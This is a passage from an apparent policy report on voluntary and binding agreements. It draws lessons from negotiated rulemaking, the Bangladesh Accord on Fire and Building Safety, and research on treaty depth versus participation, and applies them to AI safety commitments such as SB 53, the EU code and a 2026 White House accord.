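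Schuck, who had proposed a version of the method in 1979, and Kochevar conclude that it works best with a moderate number of easily identified parties whose interests are well defined and opposed. They cite the talks over four dams in Maine as a good example, in which a paper company, environmental groups and regulators agreed on licence terms between 1994 and 1997. They think the method suited a national education law much less well, because that law affected parents, businesses, test publishers and many others. By this standard, unanimous bargaining suited Hollywood's contracts but not New York's attempt to cover nearly all city software. Agencies have lost interest in the method. They formed about seven committees a year in the 1990s but announced only 13 negotiations between December 2007 and April 2013, and statutes required 11 of those.

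### The Bangladesh factory safety accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,129 workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed a five-year contract on factory safety. According to WSR Network's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020), a public campaign had targeted H&M and then its competitors. At the launch, 43 companies from 13 countries joined, and more than 200 eventually signed.

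The Accord on Fire and Building Safety is useful here because it was private and voluntary to join, like most AI pledges, but legally binding on those who joined. James, Miles and colleagues (2018), in *Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry*, describe the main duties. Each brand had to:

- require its supplier factories to accept independent safety inspections;
- let the accord publish the inspection reports;
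- make the factories carry out the necessary repairs;
- pay prices high enough for them to afford those repairs;
- stop buying from any factory that refused to comply.

A complaint against a brand went first to a steering committee of three union representatives, three company representatives and a chair from the International Labour Organization. The losing side could appeal to binding arbitration. A union could then ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award under an international convention on arbitration.

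The negotiators agreed that engineers would decide which repairs each building needed, instead of listing the repairs in the contract. The engineers inspected each factory's fire, electrical and structural safety, then set out the repairs and a deadline for each, from immediately to about a year. The negotiators therefore didn't have to agree on the technical details themselves. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, a high degree of delegation made up for the text's lack of precision.

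By October 2016, engineers had inspected 1,551 factories, found nearly 120,000 defects and confirmed repairs to more than 60,000 of them. The accord had issued warnings or taken similar steps against 472 suppliers, and brands had stopped doing business with 41. Many repairs were well behind schedule, and James and colleagues could not determine how often brands had helped to pay for them.

The accord reported these figures itself, and they measure repairs rather than accidents prevented. Without a comparison group, they can't show how many repairs owners would have made anyway after such a disaster. They are still much better evidence of changed behaviour than a count of signatures. Brands and unions have renewed the arrangement several times, and the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* describes the 2023 version as legally binding too.

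The Bangladesh accord is an exception to the pattern of the legal backstop. James and colleagues conclude that private regulation can improve safety "even in the absence of strong public regulatory support". Brands faced severe public criticism if they didn't sign, as AI companies do, but the unions used that pressure to get a contract they could enforce. The White House accord of 2026 gives no outside party a similar right, so a union or consumer group can't take a company to arbitration for skipping its promised audit. An AI agreement could give an outside party that right and let inspectors decide what each company must fix. But the inspectors would have a harder job than the engineers in Bangladesh, because engineers largely agree on what makes a fire exit unsafe, while AI researchers don't yet agree on how much risk is too much.

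### Depth and participation

Walmart, Gap and other North American companies refused the accord's terms and set up their own Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which James and colleagues call "less onerous". NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* points out that the Alliance also inspected factories and oversaw repairs.

An agreement that everyone will sign may require very little. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this argument about treaties. Other researchers had noticed that states usually keep their treaty commitments even when enforcement is weak, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and colleagues accepted the observation but not the conclusion. They argued that states often comply because they write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. An agreement's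 depth is how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it, and a high rate of compliance does not show how deep an agreement is.

Suppose three AI developers already test their models for 2, 10 and 20 days before release. If an agreement requires two days, all three can sign and comply without doing any more testing. If it requires 15 days, the second developer might sign and add five days, while the first refuses. The 15-day agreement then has fewer members but leads to more testing. However, it doesn't cover the developer that tests least, which may be the one that most needed a rule.

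The trade-off between depth and participation is sharper for some provisions than for others. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) treats depth as having several parts, including the specificity of obligations and whether they are monitored. It found that more specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Help for members increased participation substantially, and procedures for settling disputes tended to increase it. Negotiators may include enforcement mainly where they expect states to tolerate it, which would hide some of its negative effect on participation. Still, the finding suggests that drafters who need more signatures should offer help with compliance before they give up on enforcement.

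An agreement can also keep its members by letting each one set its own level of commitment. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade rules, notes that the few tests comparing different agreements have found little sign of a trade-off between deeper commitments and wider membership. It cites Gilligan's (2004) argument that there should be no trade-off when each member can choose a different level of policy. The EU code lets each company set its own risk limits, which probably helped it attract signatories, but a company can choose a limit close to the risk it already accepts.

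The five successes differ considerably in depth. Hollywood's AI terms were clearly deep, since the studios had refused the writers' proposals before the strike, but they bound the fewest parties of the five. The landmine treaty was deep for members that had large stockpiles to destroy, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

SB 53 and the EU code required less change from the leading developers, which already did much of what the two texts require. The provisions that demand more change are probably the incident deadlines in both texts and, in the code, outside evaluators' access to models with few safeguards. Colorado's Act still requires many employers to provide new notices and human reviews, but removing the duty of care eliminated much of the change it would have required.

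Two of these five, SB 53 and the Colorado Act, are statutes, so the companies they cover can't opt out as Meta did when it refused to sign a code. The bills still needed legislators' votes and a governor's approval, and companies lobbied both the legislators and the governors. The veto of SB 1047 showed that needing a governor's approval can limit how much a law requires, much as needing signatures limits how much a treaty requires.
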